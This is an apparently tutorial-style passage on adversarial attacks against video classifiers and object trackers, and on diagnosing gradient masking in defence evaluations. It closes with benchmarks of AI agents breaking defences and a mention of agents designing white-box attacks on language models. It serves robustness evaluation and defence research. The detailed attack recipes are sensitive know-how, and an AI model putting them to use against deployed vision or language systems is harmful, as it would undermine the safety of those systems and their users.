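| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 23.34% | 45.54% | 48.95% | 29.33% |
| VideoChat | 23.67% | 63.09% | 60.24% | 26.08% |
| Video-LLaMA | 45.89% | 74.91% | 53.81% | 17.07% |

Copying raised the average success rate from 32.65% to 57.98%. More elaborate ways of filling the gaps did worse. Interpolating between key frames gave 52.55%, and moving the perturbation along with the estimated motion gave 42.69%.

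The accuracy columns are more reliable than the success rate, which counts answers that change from right to wrong but not those that change from wrong to right. A weaker attack in the same study had a success rate of 21.47% against Video-LLaMA, although accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

Perturbing every frame does little to help an attack that transfers poorly between models. A white-box attack on Video-LLaMA succeeded 64.14% of the time on that model but averaged 17% on the other three. Copying the perturbation to all frames raised that average to 22%. An attacker who tests only on other models could therefore confuse poor transfer with a frame-sampling problem.

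### Budgets over time

An ℓ∞ epsilon limits the change to each pixel value in every frame, so it works the same way for a clip of any length. An ℓ2 limit can apply to each frame or to the whole clip, and these are different constraints. If each of 16 frames has a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the perturbation to the whole clip has an ℓ2 size of 2. Perturbing one frame by 2 and leaving the other 15 unchanged gives the same size for the whole clip.

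To favour the second option, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, used the ℓ2,1 norm, which adds up the ℓ2 sizes of the frames:

$$\|\delta\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_2$$

In the example, the spread-out perturbation now has size 8 and the concentrated one still has size 2. Wei and colleagues also used a mask to fix in advance which frames the attack could change. Their targets processed each frame with a convolutional network and passed the results to a recurrent network, which carries information forward from frame to frame. They tested the attack on UCF101, a set of videos with 101 types of action, using 40 frames per video:

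| Frames changed | Videos misclassified |
|---|---|
| 40 | 100% |
| First 8 | 100% |
| First 4 | 91.8% |
| First 1 | 59.7% |

Attacks on fewer frames required larger perturbations. The average perturbation in the one-frame attack was about 28 times that in the 40-frame attack, but the time per step fell from 2.85 seconds to 0.09 because the attack computed far fewer derivatives.

Wei and colleagues attribute these results to the recurrent network's memory, which carries the effect of the first frames to the later ones. In support of this explanation, attacks that changed 20 frames fooled the three recurrent networks on 95% to 100% of videos, but fooled a version that averaged the frames on 87.3%.

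Single-frame attacks can also work on models without memory. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% from changing one frame for I3D, which uses convolutions across time and has no recurrent part. That attack searched for the most influential frame instead of using the first, and it could distort the frame's geometry as well as its pixel values. It measured quality by structural similarity rather than a norm, so the two one-frame results don't use the same perturbation budget.

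### Live streams and unknown clip boundaries

On a live stream, an attacker can't compute a new perturbation for each clip in time, so Li and colleagues trained a single perturbation in advance that could be used on any video. It was a repeating loop of 16 frames that changed each pixel value by at most 10 grey levels. The goal was to make the model misclassify one action, such as applying lipstick, without changing its labels for all other actions.

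The target, C3D, classified a sliding window of 16 frames, and the attacker didn't know where each window began. If a window began at the ninth frame of the looped perturbation, C3D received perturbation frames 9 to 16 followed by 1 to 8. A perturbation trained for one alignment fooled C3D on 84.49% of lipstick clips when the windows matched, but on an average of 68.26% across all 16 offsets.

The solution was to train on every cyclic shift of the loop, an application of EOT to time:

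$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,o}\big[L\big(F(x + \mathrm{roll}(\delta, o)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{roll}(\delta, o)$ moves the perturbation by $o$ frames and puts the frames that fall off one end back at the other. For the actions that were to stay correct, the attack lowered the loss instead. The average success rate rose to about 84%, and C3D still classified about 87% of the other clips correctly. (Without an attack, it got 91.8% of them right.)

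The gain was larger on Jester, a set of hand gestures in which the order of the frames matters more. For "sliding hand right", average success rose from 52.42% to 85.14%. Li and colleagues also tried applying the same perturbation to every frame, which makes alignment irrelevant. This did about as well on UCF101 and "sliding hand right", but on "shaking hand" success fell from 79.03% to 70.92%.

### Flickering

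Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, restricted the perturbation even more severely. They added a single colour to each whole frame, so the video only seems to flicker. Their version of I3D took 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or 13.5 million values, but the attack had just 270 numbers to choose, three per frame. The derivative for each is a sum over the frame's pixels:

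$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_{t,c}} = \sum_{h,w} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t,h,w,c}}$$

A flicker attack adds the same offset to every pixel in a frame, so the gradient for that offset is the sum of the pixel gradients. Positive and negative pixel gradients cancel in this sum, so a flicker generally has to be stronger than an attack that sets each pixel separately.

Tests of the flickering attack on the video classifier I3D used clips from Kinetics-400, which covers 400 types of action, and excluded those that I3D already misclassified. Perturbations made for individual videos fooled I3D every time, with an average change of only 1% of the pixel range. A single universal flicker, applied to all videos, fooled it on 93.0% of them, but the average change was 15.5%, or about 40 grey levels. A version trained on random time shifts, so that it did not need to be synchronised with the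 video, reached 83.1%. On three other networks, universal flickers succeeded on 77.1% to 90.3% of videos.

Much of the universal attack's success comes from the strength of the flicker. With a limit of 20% of the pixel range, random flicker fooled I3D on up to 48.0% of videos. With a limit of 5% (about 13 grey levels), the optimised flicker succeeded on 26.2% and random flicker on up to 12.2%.

A limit on pixel values also doesn't fully capture how noticeable a perturbation is. Pony and colleagues penalised sudden changes between frames as well as the size of the perturbation. In one example, a smooth flicker with an average change of 7.45% was less noticeable than a rough one with 2.97%. They also reproduced the attack in a real room with a coloured light bulb, where I3D classified a person ironing as drawing, but they give no success rate for this test. The universal version of the attack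 was visible to people in the room.

### Optical flow

Some video classifiers take a second input, optical flow, which records how far each point moves from one frame to the next. A separate algorithm often computes the flow before the network runs. The gradient then reaches the flow but not the pixels. Changing the flow directly doesn't solve this, because there may be no video that produces the altered flow.

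The attacker needs a differentiable way to compute optical flow. Pony and colleagues describe a 2018 attack by Inkawhich and colleagues that estimated the flow with FlowNet2, a neural network, and used its gradients for FGSM. If the real system computes flow with another algorithm, FlowNet2 serves as the differentiable substitute in BPDA. Attacking only the colour input, as Pony and colleagues did with I3D, avoids the problem if the model works without flow. But it gives little evidence about a model that combines both inputs, particularly since they consider the flow input easier to influence.

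### Compression and other changes to the file

Video codecs such as H.264 interrupt the gradient path at more points than JPEG does. For each block of pixels, the encoder searches earlier or later frames for a similar block, stores the displacement, and compresses only the remaining difference. The choice of block is discrete, and the compression includes rounding. A small change to one frame may vanish because the encoder copies the block from a neighbouring frame, or it may spread to every frame that the encoder predicts from the changed one.

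*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) notes that training can't backpropagate through a real codec because the codec isn't differentiable. The paper treats JPEG and video codecs as one family of methods but leaves open whether robustness to one carries over to another. An attacker can use BPDA, which replaces the codec with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass, but an approximation that treats frames separately would miss the dependencies between them.

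Recent tests cover only part of this problem. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) perturbs videos so that Video-LLaMA can't caption them properly, and reports that the perturbations survive conversion with FFV1. This codec is lossless, so the test mainly checks that the perturbations survive saving. They also survived shrinking from 224×224 to 112×112 pixels and smoothing with a mean filter, after the attack had included these steps in the model.

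*Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) tests an attack that moves a video up the results of a text search. Under JPEG compression and frame shuffling, the attack kept an overall lead of 7 to 10% over two older attacks. JPEG compresses each frame separately, so the result doesn't extend to H.264, where frames depend on one another.

The broadest comparison comes from VCR-Bench, which used 100 videos from Kinetics-400 and an epsilon of 8/255 for white-box attacks. These are some of its robust accuracies, averaged over the models. I-FGSM is FGSM repeated in small steps, MI-FGSM adds momentum, and the last column is an attack by Korhonen and colleagues:

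| Change to the video | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| Shuffled frames | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% |

Changes along the time axis did almost nothing against the first two attacks, and the median made the models slightly worse. Moving pixels within the frame helped more. The benchmark's policy is to include a defence in the attack wherever possible, but the table doesn't mark where this happened, so the higher figures could reflect attacks that ignored the defence. The table also has no results for JPEG or a video codec.

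Plinskiy and colleagues kept frame sampling fixed in all their runs, so their results don't measure the effect of changing it. They suggest that how a model combines frames matters more for robustness than its general architecture. Their main example is TAdaFormer, a video transformer with a robust accuracy of 40.38%, while no other model exceeded 29%. But attacks on TAdaFormer used an average of 18.86 of the 20 allowed steps, more than for nearly every other model, so some may have failed only because they ran out of steps.

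### Tracking

A common type of tracker first detects the objects in each frame, then decides which detection belongs to which existing track. It predicts where each tracked object should be, calculates a cost for every possible pair (for example, 1 minus the IoU of the predicted and detected boxes), and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. That choice is discrete. Suppose two tracks, A and B, have these costs:

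| | Detection 1 | Detection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Track A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Track B | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The correct pairs cost 0.5 in total and the swapped pairs 1.3. A small change to the boxes changes the costs but not the pairs, so the identities have a derivative of zero. The attacker can raise the difference between the totals instead:

$$M = (c_{A1} + c_{B2}) - (c_{A2} + c_{B1})$$

$M$ is −0.8 in this example, and the identities swap once it rises above zero. It works like the difference between two logits in a classifier attack. The gradient of $M$ reaches the pixels through the detected boxes, as long as the boxes are taken before any step that detaches them. If two boxes don't overlap, their IoU is constant at zero, so an objective based on distance gives a more useful gradient.

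Many attacks target the detector and leave the matching alone, using the losses for hiding objects or shifting boxes. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists Tracker Hijacking (2020), which perturbs only a few frames but causes long-lasting tracking failures. The tracker's motion prediction makes this possible.

For example, a simple tracker might estimate an object's speed from its last two boxes and accept a match if the IoU is at least 0.3. Suppose an attack shifts the detected box of a stationary object, 20 pixels wide, by 8 pixels in one frame. The shifted box has an IoU of 0.43 with the predicted box, so the tracker accepts it and estimates a speed of 8 pixels per frame. It then predicts that the object will be 16 pixels from its true position. In the next frame, which is unaltered, the correct box has an IoU of only 0.11 with the prediction, so the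 tracker rejects it and starts a new track while the old one drifts away. Real trackers smooth their speed estimates, so one altered frame may not be enough to break the track.

This attack would hardly affect mAP because only one frame contains a wrong box. An evaluator has to count lost tracks and changed identities to detect the attack's effect.

Single-object trackers receive the object's box in the first frame and search for the object near its last known position in each later frame, so they don't need to match several detections. The attacker can use the distance between the predicted and true boxes as the loss. The search area still depends on the previous prediction, and if the software crops it at whole-pixel positions, the gradient is computed as if that position were fixed. The survey cites RTAA (2020), which also uses the tracker's recent predictions when it attacks the next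 frame.

### Video support in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

According to its documentation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts video input for its adversarial patch attacks and for Adversarial Texture, an attack on object trackers. Adversarial Texture needs the ground-truth bounding box in every frame and can also take the tracker's starting box. If objects pass in front of the texture, a mask of them can keep the attack from updating the hidden part.

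Dimension order differs even between attacks for the same framework. The PyTorch patch attack takes input in the order frames, channels, height, width, while Adversarial Texture, also for PyTorch, puts the channels last. PyTorch's three-dimensional convolutions take channels before frames. The model wrapper therefore has to reorder the array, using PyTorch operations to preserve the gradient.

Two settings of Adversarial Texture are easy to get wrong. The documentation describes `x_min` as the patch's vertical position and `y_min` as its horizontal position, the reverse of the usual meaning. The default step size of 1/255 suits only pixel values between 0 and 1. On the 0–255 scale, all 500 default steps could change a value by only about two grey levels, so the tracker would probably look robust.

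## How to tell a blocked gradient from a robust model

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack had no useful gradient to follow. A few tests can often tell which. An evaluator should start with those that need only a few images, because a full attack is pointless if the gradient is faulty. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates several of these tests and checks the gradient on just ten images.

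### Zeros in the gradient

The evaluator computes the input gradient for a few correctly classified images and looks for zeros, missing values and error messages. Pintor and colleagues flag an image if its whole gradient is zero or the calculation fails.

To find what is blocking the gradient, the evaluator can print the gradient at each step of the model, working back from the loss to the pixels. The fix for a rounding step is BPDA, and the fix for a saturated softmax is a loss based on the logits.

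Some zeros are correct, such as those for video frames that the model never samples or pixels that resizing discards.

### Finite differences

A nonzero gradient can still be wrong, so the next test compares it with measured changes in the loss. For a direction $u$ and a small step $h$, these two quantities should be close:

$$\frac{L(x+hu,\,y) - L(x-hu,\,y)}{2h} \approx u \cdot \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

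Testing each direction takes two runs of the model. The most informative direction is the sign of the gradient, because FGSM moves that way. For this direction, the right side is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. If the left side is zero or negative, moving in the attack's direction doesn't raise the loss.

The result depends on the step. These are the slopes of the three-pixel classifier's score for the first pixel, at a value of 0.5:

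| Preprocessor | Software's gradient | Measured, $h$ = 0.0001 | Measured, $h$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rounding, attacked with BPDA | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sine | −10.6 | −10.6 | 2 |

Comparing the software's gradient with the slope measured over a tiny step tests the code. If the measured slope is nonzero but the software returns a zero gradient or none at all, a call such as `detach` has probably broken the gradient path. Agreement shows only that the software differentiated the function correctly, as it does for both the rounding and the sine preprocessor. BPDA's gradient is useful even though it disagrees with the slope over a tiny step. The slope over a step about as large as the perturbation is a better guide to whether a gradient will help an attacker.

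With a randomised model, both runs must use the same random numbers. The step also can't be too small, because at a loss of 0.55 and a step of $10^{-7}$, 32-bit rounding alone can change the measured slope by 0.3.

Pintor and colleagues use a related check for noisy gradients. They pick 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image and flag the image if the loss at those points differs from its original value by an average of 10% or more. The k-winners-take-all defence and a defence that randomly transforms its input both triggered this check on all ten images. A model that rounds its input pixels usually wouldn't trigger it, because its loss stays constant over such short distances.

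### The loss during the attack

The evaluator then runs PGD on a few images and plots the complete model's loss at every step. Carlini and colleagues expect steady progress at almost every step, and suggest a smaller step size if the loss moves the wrong way. A loss that is flat from the start suggests a useless gradient, and one that is still rising at the end means the attack stopped too soon.

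For an epsilon of 8/255, they say white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defence needed a million. Their simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. Pintor and colleagues measure how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps, and flag the image if it was 1% or more. The original test of an ensemble defence used ten steps of PGD, and this check flagged every image in it. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

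A loss curve that levels off doesn't prove that PGD found the highest loss, because it may be stuck on a flat region. The curve is also misleading if it comes from a simplified model. One JPEG defence was first evaluated by attacking the network without the compression and then testing the images on the full defence. When Pintor and colleagues repeated this evaluation, 78% of the images fooled the simplified model but not the real one, and robust accuracy was 74%. PGD with BPDA reduced robust accuracy to 1%.

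Sometimes an attack finds an adversarial image but the software discards it. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks returned the last image even if only an earlier one was adversarial. This affected 23% of images in the original test of k-winners-take-all and 33% in the test of random transformations. Keeping the best image found during the attack fixes the problem. If the defence is random, the evaluator should then retest that image with new random numbers.

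### Larger epsilons

With an epsilon of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With an epsilon of 1, the attacker can submit any image, and a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against epsilon until accuracy reaches zero. According to Athalye and colleagues, a curve that stays flat as epsilon grows is a sign of obfuscated gradients.

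The number of steps or their size has to grow with epsilon. Otherwise the attack can't reach the new limit, and the curve stays flat even if the gradient is useful.

A fall in accuracy to the level of guessing doesn't show that the gradient works, because large random changes also make a picture unrecognisable. With ten classes, that alone could bring accuracy down to 10%. To reduce it from there to zero, the attack has to steer the image towards a wrong class.

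Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of AutoAttack's PGD on six published robust models, with no limit on perturbation size. The attacks failed on two to five images out of ten for five models, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six robustness evaluations are unreliable, which is too strong for the first five. An unlimited attack that gets stuck shows that the attack method has a weakness, but not how many adversarial examples it missed within 8/255. The sixth case is much more suspicious, because that model also had a robust accuracy of 90%, compared with 47% to 65% for the others.

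### Comparing attacks

A weaker attack should not beat a stronger one. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so if FGSM fools more images, PGD is probably stuck or badly configured. A white-box attacker can also ignore the gradient, so Square Attack, transferred examples or random noise shouldn't succeed where a good white-box attack fails. For the random noise test, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within epsilon of an image.

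In its designers' own tests, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for another model. Athalye and colleagues took this gap as a sign of shattered gradients, and their attack with BPDA confirmed it.

These comparisons should be made image by image. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, the model may misclassify the same 40% of images under both attacks, or two sets of images with no overlap. In the second case, it classifies only 20% of images correctly under both. Carlini and colleagues therefore count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

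Comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks can miss gradient masking if both fail. *Square Attack* describes its method as unaffected by masking because it uses no gradients, but random outputs hinder any search by obscuring whether a change helped. Carlini and colleagues name randomised models as the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable models that still mask their gradients, and warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles of such models. An evaluator can fix the random numbers and attack the resulting model. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't the cause, and the attack itself is probably at fault.

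Adversarial training is the standard example of a defence that passes the checks for blocked gradients. Mądry and colleagues had run all the comparisons that Athalye and colleagues recommend, and found that their attacks succeeded on some images and failed on others.

#### What AutoAttack checks by itself

AutoAttack automates part of this comparison. It combines two versions of PGD (one with cross-entropy loss and one with DLR loss), Square Attack, and FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported.

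AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so it can't adapt to an unusual defence. A copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms lists automatic checks, added in September 2021, for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. According to Pintor and colleagues, these cases include random outputs and zero gradients. RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, also flags a model if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks do. The flag can miss a faulty evaluation, because Square Attack may fail as well.

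Pintor and colleagues compared AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with attacks that they had repaired by hand, using 100 images per defence:

| Defence | Original attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
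| Classifier with a rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither loss was reliable alone. DLR avoided the saturated softmax of the distilled network, but did much worse than cross-entropy on the last two defences. The rejection classifier gave nearly equal scores to all classes for unfamiliar images, which made DLR's denominator extremely small. With either loss, the two defences with noisy gradients kept some of their accuracy under attack. The repaired attack averaged over many nearby points for these defences.

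Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still break a model that triggers none of their indicators. Carlini and colleagues give a similar warning about their own checklist, and add that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every item on it.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these tests look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly, by giving it a model that certainly has an adversarial example:

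1. For each image, they sample some points close to it and at least one point at the full distance epsilon.
2. They run all the points through every layer of the model except the last.
3. They train a new last layer with two classes, which must separate the near points from the far ones without error. Every far point is then an adversarial example.
4. They run the original attack on this new model and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

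The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. A random search with about the same number of queries shows how hard the test is. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, passing is only weak evidence that the attack works.

FGSM would fail this test on the three-pixel classifier that rounds its input. Points within 0.04 of the image all round to (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), and the far point could be (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). A new last layer can separate the two, but it comes after the rounding, so the gradient is still zero and FGSM finds nothing.

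Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed on 11 of them. Two of those defences had not been broken before. In the test of one, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code let batch normalisation keep updating its statistics, so the model changed while the attack ran. Freezing the statistics and increasing the attack from 20 steps to 75 raised the success rate on the test to 100% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

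The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, rejects inputs it identifies as adversarial, but its designers' attack ignored this filter. Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test for such defences, because an attack that ignores the filter might pass if the filter rarely rejects anything. The planted example has to escape the filter in one version and trigger it in the other. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on these versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the filter scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

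Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because the new model makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

A test can also be too hard. Four improved attacks failed it even though they had broken the defences they targeted. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that still stronger attacks exist in these cases, but acknowledge that a planted example can be harder to find than a natural one. They advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes, while checking that random search still does much worse than the attack. The standard version also assumes that the last layer is linear.

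### Four versions of Sabre

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters the input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it in 2024. Its designers claimed that on CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255, the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for earlier defences.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found several of the warning signs above in Sabre's published results. Sabre kept about 92.66% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.5, which is impossible against a working attack. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. The evaluation included no gradient-free attacks or tests with random noise.

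He then broke four successive versions of the code. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Version | Problem | Apparent robust accuracy | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unnecessary BPDA | 89% | 0% |
| Second | rounding with reversed slopes | not given | 0% |
| Third | rounding with zero slopes | 90% | 0% |
| Fourth | attack steps in the wrong direction | 100% | 4% |

The filter in the original code was already differentiable, but the evaluation wrapped it in BPDA and replaced its derivative with the identity, which gave the attack a worse gradient. Removing the wrapper reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 5% at an epsilon of 0.3, and to 0% once Carlini raised the number of steps from 7 to 100.

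Diallo and Patras accepted this result and added a step that rounds the pixels. They said that it had always been part of the defence and that they had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. To keep the defence differentiable, they wrote their own rounding function. For a pixel value $v$, scaled so that the function rounds to whole numbers, the code works out to

$$r(v) = \lfloor v \rfloor + b - c\,v$$

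where $b$ is 1 if $v$ is past the midpoint between two whole numbers and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a small positive constant. Between jumps, the slope is $-c$. As with the sine preprocessor, the negative slope sends every pixel the wrong way, however small it is. Comparing the gradient with a tiny finite difference would not have exposed the fault, because both give $-c$. A difference wider than the gap between rounding levels would have given a slope close to 1.

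This time BPDA was appropriate, and adding it raised attack success on CIFAR-10 to 100%. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself because the designers had not supplied one. On MNIST, where the code rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. This resistance is real, but Carlini attributes it to the rounding alone, against which a 2017 paper had reported a 13% attack success rate. When he rounded to one decimal place instead, the attack always succeeded.

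The third version, released in late May 2024 with a trained CIFAR-10 model, rounded values inside the filter to eight levels without smoothing, so the gradient was exactly zero and PGD made no progress. Carlini removed the rounding line during the attack and restored it for the final test. The attack succeeded, although leaving such a step out of the forward pass often weakens an attack, as it did with thermometer encoding.

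In early June, the designers removed all the rounding, which they had earlier called necessary, and said this version matched the original experiments. Their own PGD test now raised accuracy to 100%, compared with the 93% reported in the paper. When Carlini reversed the sign of the step size, accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. He doesn't know why the gradient pointed the wrong way. He sent the designers the adversarial examples, but writes that they were unwilling to check them.

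Carlini's paper includes the designers' reply to his criticisms of their evaluation, though not to the four attacks. They argue that Sabre filters more strongly when it finds more noise, which could make attacked inputs easier to classify than clean ones. They accept the theoretical limit at an epsilon of 0.5, but say it doesn't guarantee that any attack will find the perturbations. This is true, but it means that the 92.66% reflects the attacks' failure rather than the model's robustness. They also say that they used BPDA to ensure differentiability whatever the implementation, and that they left attacks designed for Sabre to future work. They say gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model, but Carlini answers that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

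### Can language-model agents make a defence attackable?

Repairs like these take expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can do them. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 that were rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. An agent succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it is without an attack.

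An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions (75%) but only 13% of the real ones. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 54% and 21%. The 13% is uncertain because the paper reports six successes in its text but nine in a graph caption.

The agent worked in four stages. It had to run the defence as a function from image to class scores, make that function differentiable, get FGSM to work, and extend it to PGD. These are the numbers of real implementations, out of 51, that passed each stage:

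| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the defence | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable version | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 20 defences before gradients mattered, mostly because it couldn't convert complicated Python preprocessing into array operations. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

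It lost nine more at the second stage, nearly always because a step had no obvious differentiable substitute, and another nine at the third because the gradient existed but was useless. In one case, the agent wrote its own derivative for a non-differentiable step, and the derivative returned the sum of the input pixels. Comparing that gradient with finite differences would reveal the error, which a check for zeros would miss. When PGD failed after FGSM had worked, the cause was again a misleading gradient, and the agents never correctly identified a fix.

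The teaching versions remove most of the obstacles in the first stage, which probably explains much of the gap between the two sets. The scores are weak evidence about current agents because the models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents designed white-box attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but they start from a model whose gradients are already available.
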